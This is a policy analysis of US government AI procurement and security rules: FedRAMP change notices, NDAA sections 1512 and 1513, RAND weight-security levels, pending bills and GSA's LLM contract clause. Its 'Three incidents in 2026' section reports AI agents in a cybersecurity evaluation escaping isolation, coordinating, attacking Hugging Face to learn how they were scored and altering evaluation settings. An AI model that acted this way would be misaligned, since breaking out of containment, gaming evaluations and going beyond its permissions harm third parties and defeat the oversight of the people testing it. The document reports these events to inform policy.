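Suppose an agency uses a hosted model to sort benefit claims, and the supplier wants to move it to a new version. Under the old process, the supplier discussed the change with the agency's authorising official and hired an assessor, who wrote a test plan. The supplier could make the change only after the official approved the plan. The assessor then tested the result, and the official could make the supplier fix any problems or return to the old version. Ignyte, a compliance software company, estimates that such requests could take three to four months. Frontier developers often release new models faster than that.

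In February 2026 FedRAMP let suppliers replace these requests with notices. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), class adding a model to an approved AI service as an "adaptive" change, provided that it doesn't expose federal data to new services. The supplier can tell FedRAMP and its customers up to ten business days after finishing the change. Staff at the benefits agency could therefore use the new model for two weeks before the agency is told.

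The notice must include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, any new security risks and a copy of the impact analysis. FedRAMP expects the supplier to verify that existing functions still work, but it doesn't require the supplier to compare the old and new models' answers. A supplier could therefore follow the rules and still miss that the new version rejects valid claims more often.

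"Transformative" changes require much more warning. A new AI capability can qualify if it handles federal data differently, such as by sending it to another company or training on it. The supplier must announce its first plans 30 business days before starting and its final plans 10 business days before. The amount of warning thus depends on where the data goes and how much the security risk changes. An agency may get no advance notice of a new model that runs on the same servers, but it might get six weeks' notice if an outside company ran the same model, even though the answers would be identical.

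Updates to a model that keeps its name are harder to classify. Suppliers don't have to give notice of "routine recurring" changes, which include normal fixes and improvements. FedRAMP's examples don't mention retraining a model or rewriting its standing instructions, so a supplier could reasonably argue that a small adjustment is routine, and the customer might never learn of it.

The notification rules also set no minimum period for keeping the old model available. The FedRAMP version of OpenAI's API includes the latest model family but no legacy models, according to the company's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. An agency that finds a fault in a new version may therefore be unable to return to the old one.

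FedRAMP had good reasons for the change. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains that suppliers often built separate government versions of their services to avoid needing permission every time they improved the main one. Those versions tended to fall behind. Letting agencies block updates also delays useful ones, including security improvements.

Agencies can regain some control through their own authorisations and contracts. They could require a fixed model version and a month to test any successor, with the old model running until testing ends. The Pentagon can already do this with its fixed copies of Claude, but a civilian agency using a hosted service has to negotiate for the right, preferably before it signs the contract.

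### Too slow, or too easy to pass?

FedRAMP's own account is some of the best evidence that the old process was too slow. FedRAMP (2025) called itself "a program operating in crisis" at the start of fiscal year 2025. Final approvals were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In mid-2024, more than 75 services that agencies had already authorised were waiting for review.

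Approvals then rose to 114 for the fiscal year by July, more than double the previous year's total (GSA, 2025). Only four services had come through the 20x pilot by then, so nearly all of the increase came from handling Rev5 applications faster. This weakens the claim that the government had to abandon the old method to clear the backlog, although 20x may still be cheaper for suppliers and easier to keep up to date.

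A quick certification achieves little if agencies don't act on it. In May 2026 most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package, according to FedTech. ChatGPT's listing showed one agency authorisation and Gemini's showed two. These counts may be too low, since FedRAMP said agencies were using pilot services widely but that it lacked data to show this. Even so, slow decisions inside agencies could easily become the next bottleneck.

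Critics on the other side worry that services can pass without adequate scrutiny. Their strongest example is Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica found that FedRAMP approved it despite years of concerns about its security. In late 2024 government reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" because Microsoft had not supplied proper documentation. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) includes extracts from the investigation, which reported that the company had for years failed to explain fully how it protected information as it moved between servers.

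But GCC High went through the older, slower process. Years of review did not produce the missing explanation, and FedRAMP approved the service anyway. The case is better evidence that officials find it hard to reject a supplier agencies already depend on than that fast reviews are lax. A frontier AI developer could gain the same advantage if agencies began using its model in their daily work before reviewers had finished.

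The 20x process has its own risks. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes that the 2026 rules largely leave suppliers to define and justify their own security methods. An automated check can show that encryption is switched on for one database, but someone still has to check whether the supplier left another database off the list. The assessor's independence is a concern under both methods. Suppliers normally choose and pay their assessors, as ProPublica points out. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* names FedRAMP itself as the assessor for Gemini's Class B certification. This avoids that conflict of interest, but it means that the office promoting faster approvals also judged the evidence.

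There is little public evidence yet on whether services approved through 20x are more or less secure than other approved services. The case for checking them continually is stronger. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to contact certified suppliers, all of which had passed a security review, about an emergency cybersecurity directive, but its messages systematically failed to reach them because of poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now requires a working security inbox for certification and sends test messages every quarter.

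## Security standards for the AI developers themselves

FedRAMP assessors examine the service that answers an agency's prompts. The developer trains the model and keeps its own copy of the weights elsewhere, and it employs the people who will build the next version. Most of this is outside the system the agency approves.

If the Pentagon runs a model in a secure government cloud but the developer guards its own copy of the weights poorly, a foreign intelligence service will target the developer's copy. According to the FAR.AI talk *Security*, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer. An attacker can also alter a model by corrupting its training data before any government review begins, and the approved service's logs would show nothing unusual.

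### What Congress ordered in December 2025

Congress addressed this gap in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must address poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, tampering by adversaries, and the exposure or theft of AI systems and data. It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

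The definitions cover what the developer holds internally, including the weights, the source code, the training data, the methods used to build the system and the software used to test it. The rules are to apply to any company that has an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such AI, including a cloud company that holds a copy of the weights.

This coverage has two gaps. A developer that sells only through a reseller may have no agreement with the Pentagon, and would then be covered only if the eventual contract clause also binds subcontractors. The section also leaves out models still in the laboratory, even those more capable than anything on sale, because it covers only systems that the Pentagon has acquired.

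Congress wanted the strictest requirements to protect the most capable systems, which skilled attackers would most want. The highest level of protection should be similar to that of national security systems, a demanding goal for a commercial company whose researchers are used to ordinary office networks.

To put the framework into contracts, the Pentagon must amend its supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation "or take other similar action". It must first weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A supplier has no duty under section 1513 until the Pentagon takes that action.

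The companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI. It required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, covering threats such as hidden instructions in a model's input and attempts to copy a model by querying it. It also required the Pentagon to review its current practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026. Another part of the act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by nation-states, according to Legis1.

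Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. The Pentagon only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026, the same day the section 1512 policy was due. Both that date and the August one have passed, and no framework or draft contract clause under section 1513 appears to be public. Developers can't build data centres to meet the framework until they have seen it. The Pentagon may still have met its deadlines, because the update and the report go to congressional committees and don't have to be published.

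The closest thing to a published rule is a Pentagon instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon offices writing proprietary software may use only AI services that follow the department's AI cybersecurity guide and have formal approval. The supplier must promise not to train outside models on government data, and must let designated officials audit how the service is used. These terms are useful, but they mostly protect what the Pentagon types into the model and would do little to stop someone from copying the weights from the developer.

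### Why the existing certification misses the weights

Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing rules as far as feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025) describes its three levels. Level 1 is for contractors with only basic contract information, who assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and has 110 requirements. Depending on the contract, the company either assesses itself or hires a certified assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for especially valuable information, and government assessors check compliance.

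All three CMMC levels apply to systems that handle the government's information. A developer normally owns its model weights, so it could earn a CMMC certificate for the network where its staff handle Pentagon documents and secure the weights however it liked on another network. Section 1513 would have to extend the certification to cover weights as well as add AI-specific controls.

CMMC has also become a weaker foundation since Congress chose it. On 13 July, the Department of War (2026) suspended Phase II, which was due to introduce outside assessments much more widely about four months later, but left self-assessments in place. Michael Duffey, the department's acquisition chief, said the decision would keep a strict baseline while "removing paralyzing costs". Cost is a reasonable concern for a machine shop with twenty employees, but much less so for a company that spends billions of dollars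 a year on computing power. The Pentagon's current review of CMMC could treat the two differently.

CMMC's history suggests that section 1513's AI framework may be slow to reach contracts. Congress started CMMC in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and its requirements began to enter contracts in November 2025, nearly six years later. At the same pace, the AI framework would reach contracts in late 2031.

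### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that each should probably stop. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to steal weights. For each one, the report estimates which attackers could manage it.

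| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
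| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Defining a security level by the attacker it must stop gives buyers a claim they can test more directly than compliance with a list of controls. A company can meet 110 requirements and still leave an obvious way in. A claim to have reached SL3 is a prediction that an attack by a team with certain resources would fail, and a buyer can hire such a team to test it. The disadvantage is that a full test of SL5 is impractical, because it would require a major intelligence agency to attack for years.

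SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much priority a state agency gives to stealing the weights. At SL4, the agency wants them among many other things and may give up when the work becomes expensive, while at SL5 it is under orders to get them at almost any price. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A first detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026. It aims for rules written for AI data centres that leave researchers as productive as possible, presumably because developers would resist anything else.

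Model weights are convenient to protect because they are a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques that make one developer's models better than another's. This know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 routes of attack and again proposes five levels. RAND calls this framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so a purchasing officer who used it would have to choose the level.

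### Where the developers place themselves

Developers mostly describe their security in terms of their own safety policies, which makes their security hard to compare. Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights, and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Shortly before the release, it amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent.

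Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. The 2025 versions recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. A customer can't tell from these recommendations what level Google has achieved. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses its own categories, "High" and "Critical", and doesn't map them to RAND levels.

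In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It gave SL5 as an example of security that a single company could hardly reach on its own. This is probably true, but it means that the customers with the most to lose from theft by a foreign state can't rely on a company's voluntary policy to prevent it.

Very little of this is independently verified in a form that buyers can read. The FAR.AI speaker notes that developers don't publicly state their RAND level. Outside auditors certify developers against general standards such as ISO 27001, but those standards weren't designed for state-backed theft of model weights. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The state can seek penalties if developers break their own published framework,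 but a company that promised little could easily comply.

### Three incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI reported, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), that five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings.

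The existing standards fit this incident poorly. RAND's levels describe people trying to gain access to a model, but here the model was the intruder. FedRAMP's reporting duty concerns federal customers' data, which does not seem to have been involved. Section 1513 comes closer because it covers monitoring and incident reports, but no contract clause had put it into effect, and it would not apply to a model that the Pentagon hadn't acquired. A rule requiring a developer to contain models during testing and tell its government customers when containment fails would have applied directly, but no such rule was in force.

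Governments responded as regulators and litigants. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed that agents escaped test environments. No government customer has publicly linked a contract decision to the break-in, and ChatGPT still held its pilot FedRAMP certification in November.

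The October intrusion at Anthropic was more conventional. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug-bounty rules, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

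CMMC would have applied only if those systems held the Pentagon's information, and nothing public suggests they did. Section 1513 mentions supply chain risks, which could include a flaw in purchased software, but its definition of covered technology lists AI components and leaves out payroll. RAND's work on know-how is more relevant, because engineers discuss techniques in internal messages.

The intrusion suggests that RAND's scale needs regular revision. The table measures attackers by people, time and money, and AI agents reduce how much of each an attacker needs. A defence that would have held off a ten-person syndicate in 2024 may now face the same quality of attack from a much smaller group. The intrusion is not evidence that Anthropic's weights were within reach, since a company can keep them on far better defended systems. Again, no purchaser is known to have acted in response. The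 Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, but it had begun months earlier over limits on military use.

On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

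If the accusation is true, this is the kind of insider that SL3 is meant to stop, although the target was conversation and not a file. Section 1513 is surprisingly weak on this threat, because its insider threat clause refers to the workforce "of the Department of Defense", which doesn't include a developer's engineers. The Pentagon could still include them, since the framework must cover all relevant aspects of security, but Congress didn't say so explicitly. A company with a facility clearance must run an insider threat programme, but it concentrates on staff with access to classified information and may never cover an engineer who works only on commercial models. No agency is publicly known to have asked OpenAI for changes after the arrest.

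### What the 2027 defence bill would add

Several proposals in Congress would fill these gaps, though none was law by mid-November 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". Other sections would fund prototypes of secure AI data centres, set security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents, and give small businesses and new entrants grants for CMMC assessments. The committee reported the bill in June, a month before the Pentagon suspended Phase II. The grants would have addressed the cost to small companies while keeping the outside check.

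A separate Senate bill shows what mandatory reporting could look like. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes the bill, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September. It would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. Counting the developer's spending means the bill would cover a large contractor that builds on someone else's model.

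These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights. They would submit the information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report espionage, unauthorised access and sabotage affecting their models, and tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute national security risk. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress.

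Under such a law, OpenAI would probably have had to report the agents' activity on its research computers. Whether the break-in at Hugging Face and the recording device had to be reported would have depended on how officials interpreted "acute" risk and "material" incident. Anthropic might not have had to report the intrusion into its business systems if it didn't affect the security of its models. S. 4656, a bill before the U.S. Congress, suits the July events better because it would define incidents to include unauthorised changes to training data, safety filters, evaluation systems and the means of updating a model.

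The House has been less interested in binding developers. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, it passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and the bill includes a programme for tracking AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. A subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee paired that programme with a framework for deploying new models quickly.

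Jackson's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in the House, would have the Pentagon write guidance on insider threats at AI contractors, but explicitly does not require contractors to adopt any measure. Another amendment, from the U.S. House (2026), calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI and for a study of a secure, Pentagon-led project to build such systems. The study would consider moving development inside the government's own security, a far bigger step than regulating suppliers.

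The two chambers still had to agree on a text. The Senate had failed in July to open debate on its bill, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over total spending and Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill to be settled together with defence funding. The reporting rules for AI developers could therefore fail because of disputes unrelated to AI.

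### Should a high level be a condition of sale?

The argument for a binding security level is that the government would lose much more than the developer if a foreign state stole a model's weights. The developer would lose some commercial advantage, but an adversary would gain a tool that the government's military relies on. A developer spending its own money will reasonably protect against only its own share of the harm. Suing it afterwards would not repair the damage, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

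Opponents worry first about speed. Strict isolation makes it harder for researchers to share code, use outside software and run experiments, and a developer that falls behind is less useful to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's current leadership gives this argument great weight. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the balancing that section 1513 requires with the Pentagon's January strategy memo, which includes the phrase "speed wins". They expect that Congress will have to press for a serious analysis. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) also treats the memo as a signal of how the Pentagon may carry out the section. But a lead of several months is worth little if a rival can copy the result, which weakens the case against isolation.

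Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for other contractors, and S. 5601 spares small companies by setting a high threshold. But SL5 could cost more than even a rich company would accept for the sake of government sales. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier developers were worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon spent it all in one year, that is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to June 2026. A developer facing a bill of billions might stop selling to the military. IFP, a think tank, published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, and some public money seems necessary if the government wants protection that the market won't pay for.

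The hardest objection to answer is that strict security requirements would leave too few suppliers. In a June memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to speed up the adoption of advanced models from several vendors. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for security testing. Requiring SL5 today would leave no eligible supplier, and requiring SL4 might leave one or none. Having so few suppliers would harm continuity.

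SL3 is a more realistic minimum. Anthropic already claims to defend against most of the attackers SL3 covers, so to pass an independent test it would have to prove roughly that claim and show that it can also defend against insiders. The Pentagon could require the test before award, share the results with other agencies in confidence, and set dates for the most capable models to reach SL4. It would also need a separate rule on containing models during testing, because a company could pass every test of its defences against thieves and its own agents could still break into someone else's computers.

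## The US contract clause for language models

The Pentagon's security framework for AI developers is not yet in any contract, but civilian agencies now have a contract clause. On 19 October 2026, GSA, the purchasing agency that runs FedRAMP, put clause 552.239-7001 into effect for purchases of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The clause covers the handling of government data, foreign influence, changes to the model and the end of the contract.

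The clause matters well beyond GSA because other agencies buy through contracts that GSA negotiates. According to Alston & Bird, the contracts the clause was written for include the Federal Supply Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

### Two memos from the White House budget office

M-25-22, the April 2025 memo that replaced M-24-18, tells agencies how to buy AI and keeps its predecessor's main measures against lock-in, such as data portability. Contracts must bar suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. The memo also tells agencies to buy American AI as far as they can. It exempts national security systems.

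M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implements President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two "unbiased AI principles" for LLMs that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that a model should not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, its main example being diversity, equity and inclusion. The supplier pays to remove the model if an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time.

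Both memos bind agencies, which have to turn them into contract terms. M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

### Three versions in seven months

GSA released the March draft through the routine process for updating its schedule contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that the process left suppliers only two weeks to comment. GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April. The second version appeared in the Federal Register on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August.

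On 28 September GSA issued the current text as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that its purchasing officers can use immediately. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation, which would require another round of public comment. The "final" text could therefore still change.

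The clause applies to new solicitations, and officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA's rules call for "appropriate consideration" when they do, according to Koses (2026) in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. This generally means giving the supplier something in return. But companies on the schedule get 60 days to accept a mass change to their contracts, and GSA can decline to extend the contracts of those that haven't accepted, according to National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026).

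The table compares the versions and gives the main purpose of each provision.

| Subject | March draft | June revision and October text | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI supplied to the government or used by a contractor in its work | June: LLMs that process government data. October: the LLM must also be a material feature of the purchase | Sets the reach of the other terms |
| American AI | American systems only, with no foreign components | June: maximise use of US-run models. October: the same, with disclosure of changes made for foreign governments | Industrial policy, partly security |
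| Licence for any lawful purpose | Included | June: replaced by a narrower licence. October: no reported return | Government control |
| Ban on refusals based on supplier policy | Included | June: dropped. October: no reported return | Government control, partly continuity |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, with daily updates | June: any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data. October: only incidents that affect the LLM and may affect government data | Security |
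| Notice of model changes | Included | October: within seven days, if the change makes the model materially worse in listed ways | Stability |
| Old and new versions together | Included | October: no reported overlap | Stability and continuity |
| Data portability | Standard formats, and no barriers to other suppliers | October: portability and deletion | Continuity |
| Suspension and termination | Allowed for failing the bias principles | June: suspension until problems are fixed, and a chance to fix them before termination. October: suspension at any time | Government control |
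| Cost of removal | Supplier pays reasonable costs | June: capped at a percentage the purchasing officer sets. October: capped at 25% of the affected order | Enforces the bias order, partly pays for a switch |

The clause is strongest on data security. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. They must generally hold it at agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services, and may not train models on it unless the contract expressly allows this. An auditor could check whether a contractor meets most of these requirements.

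### The licence and the ban on refusals

The two most contentious provisions in the March draft would have let the government use a model for any lawful purpose and barred contractors from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of a company's own policies. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) describes the ban on refusals as applying to "discretionary" policies. GSA removed both provisions in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

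The government had a reasonable concern that a tool an agency had paid for might not do the work, since a company can change its usage policy for reasons unrelated to the agency. Many officials would add that elected governments should decide which lawful tasks the state performs.

The ban was a poor way to deal with this, though. If a refusal came from the model's training, a reseller would have been promising something it could not deliver. Developers use discretionary policies to stop their models from giving instructions for biological weapons, so the ban, read literally, could have covered safeguards that most agencies want. A developer unwilling to drop its limits might also have stopped selling to civilian agencies.

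With both provisions gone, a developer's usage policy probably still applies to many civilian contracts. The clause overrides commercial terms that conflict with it, but a usage policy that bans mass surveillance, for example, no longer conflicts with it.

The best protection against a supplier that withdraws comes from GSA's general terms for commercial products and services rather than from the AI clause. Under those terms, a supplier may not revoke or suspend the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. If it thinks an agency has broken the agreement, it must use the legal process for contract disputes and keep performing in the meantime. It also can't impose new terms after the award that reduce the level of service or limit the government's rights unless the government agrees. The AI clause supplements these terms without replacing them, according to Mondaq.

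The clause sets a real continuity standard, but the supplier of a hosted model could still cut off access and argue about it later. It is less clear how far the standard would bind a developer that supplies the agency through another company. The standard also lasts only as long as the contract, which the supplier can decline to renew.

The Pentagon's January strategy calls for contracts that permit any lawful use. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect. GSA's deviation applies only to GSA's purchasing offices, so its retreat in June doesn't limit what a military office can ask for in its contracts. A developer that sells to both GSA and the military may have to negotiate its usage limits twice.

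### What "American AI" came to mean

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States", citing M-25-22 for the idea. But the memo only expresses a preference for American AI, while the draft required it. The draft's ban on components made, developed or controlled by foreign entities could have excluded an American model because of one piece of foreign software. Few suppliers could have traced every component, and identifying the origin of harmless ones seems unlikely to have improved the government's security.

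The June revision returned to a position close to the memo's. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a duty to maximise the use of models run in the United States. The October text keeps that duty and adds that the systems should be protected against foreign government control and forced disclosure of data. It would be hard for a contractor to know when it had "maximised" its use of American systems, and equally hard for an officer to prove a breach.

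The duty to disclose is more useful because it gives the agency something specific to test and covers developers that no exclusion order names. After making reasonable checks, contractors must say whether anyone modified or configured the LLM at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A company selling a tool based on a Chinese model would probably have to disclose any training meant to satisfy Chinese political rules.

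But the clause's literal wording could also cover an American developer that adjusted its model to comply with European law. If nearly every large developer has something to disclose, officials will need to distinguish routine legal compliance from political control. The clause would work better if it required developers to describe the change and its effect on the model's answers.

GSA also had to decide how to treat models that anyone can download. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the June text, and lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the main complaints. The October text partly addresses that complaint. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down the supply chain for a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes the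 weights, code and training data. The exception does not cover models with only their weights published, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The exception makes some sense because outsiders can search published training data for planted material. But the data sets are enormous and very few agencies will search them, so the exception may do more to reward openness than to make any particular purchase safer.

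### Notice when a model gets worse

The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that materially increases bias in the model's output, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. This duty covers changes that affect the model's answers, which FedRAMP's change notices largely leave out.

Seven days is a long time for an agency that uses the model every day, though it is short by the standards of contract administration. Suppose an office processes 400 benefit claims a day and an update makes the model miss one document in twenty. If the supplier reports the change on the seventh day, the office may already have processed about 2,000 claims over five working days. Under M-25-22, agencies should seek notice before suppliers add new AI features. Such notice would at least have let the office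 pause.

The word "material" appears twice in the test, and the contractor is the first to judge what counts as material. If accuracy on an agency's documents falls from 94% to 91%, one company might report it and another might regard it as normal variation. A contractor that never compares the versions may not notice the drop. An agency could settle this by writing its own test set and a threshold, such as a drop of two percentage points, into the order.

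The list of changes is also uneven, because a supplier has to report weaker guardrails but has to report stronger ones only if they degrade performance. An agency in public health or law enforcement may worry more about a model that suddenly refuses ordinary work, so it should ask for refusals to count as a loss of performance.

The more serious loss since March is the overlap between model versions. The first draft would have given agencies access to the old and new models at the same time, so staff could compare them and stay on the old one while they fixed problems. Neither Will nor MeriTalk mentions an overlap in the October text. Suppliers had a fair objection to requiring one in every contract, because running two models takes extra computing power and a reseller can't keep offering a model after its developer retires it. An agency that wants an overlap now has to negotiate for it.

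### A small contractor's document tool

The clause makes the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, responsible even when another company built the model. For example, the prime contractor could be a ten-person firm with a $200,000 order from an agency for a tool that summarises public comments on proposed regulations. The tool sends each comment to a large developer's model in a commercial cloud.

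The October clause applies to the firm's summarising tool. It expressly covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools when the LLM is a material feature, and summarising is this tool's purpose. The June version might have exempted the tool, since Jones Walker describes that version as exempting LLMs in common commercial products such as word processors.

| Duty | What the firm can do itself | What it needs from the developer or cloud company |
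|---|---|---|
| Keep government data separate | Set up separate storage and access rules in its own application | Separation of prompts while the model processes them |
| Use approved services | Choose a cloud service with FedRAMP authorisation | The service has to keep that authorisation |
| No training on government data | Not train on it | Terms that forbid the others from doing so |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Report breaches of its own application | Prompt news of breaches elsewhere |
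| Report a worse model within seven days | Run the same test comments regularly | News of each update, and what changed |
| Disclose changes made for foreign governments | Ask | The answer |
| Make reasonable efforts towards accuracy | Write good instructions and show uncertainty in the summaries | Everything that depends on training |
| Provide a record of the model's steps | Log which documents the tool retrieved and what it did with them | A summary of any reasoning steps the model records |
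| Return and delete data at the end | Export and delete its own copies | Deletion of any copies the others hold |

The firm can do most of the data-handling work itself, but it depends heavily on others for information about the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns contractors about this dependence and advises them to update their agreements with suppliers. But a ten-person firm is unlikely to persuade one of the world's largest cloud companies to change its standard terms.

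One of GSA's concessions may have made this harder. The June text would have imposed obligations on the whole LLM supply chain, including companies with no direct part in the government contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Nvidia objected that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the October text largely adopts that principle. The contractor now has to pass terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

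This makes sense for protecting data. A company that publishes a model and never sees a prompt has nothing to delete. But on a service such as Amazon Bedrock, where developers can't see customers' prompts, the cloud company handles the data and the developer apparently falls outside the rule. Yet only the developer knows how it retrained the model and whether a foreign government asked for the change. The firm therefore owes the agency information that its suppliers may not be obliged to provide.

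GSA lets the firm vet subcontractors by relying on their written assurances and on existing FedRAMP or audit documents. Incident reports filed under FedRAMP also satisfy the clause's reporting requirement if they contain substantially the same information and the purchasing officer receives them at the same time.

The vetting standard is less clear. Will treats the new "best efforts" wording as tougher than the June draft's "due diligence". But contractors must use best efforts to conduct due diligence. A duty to try hard to check a supplier may be weaker than a duty to check it, so the firm's lawyer would want the standard clarified before a breach.

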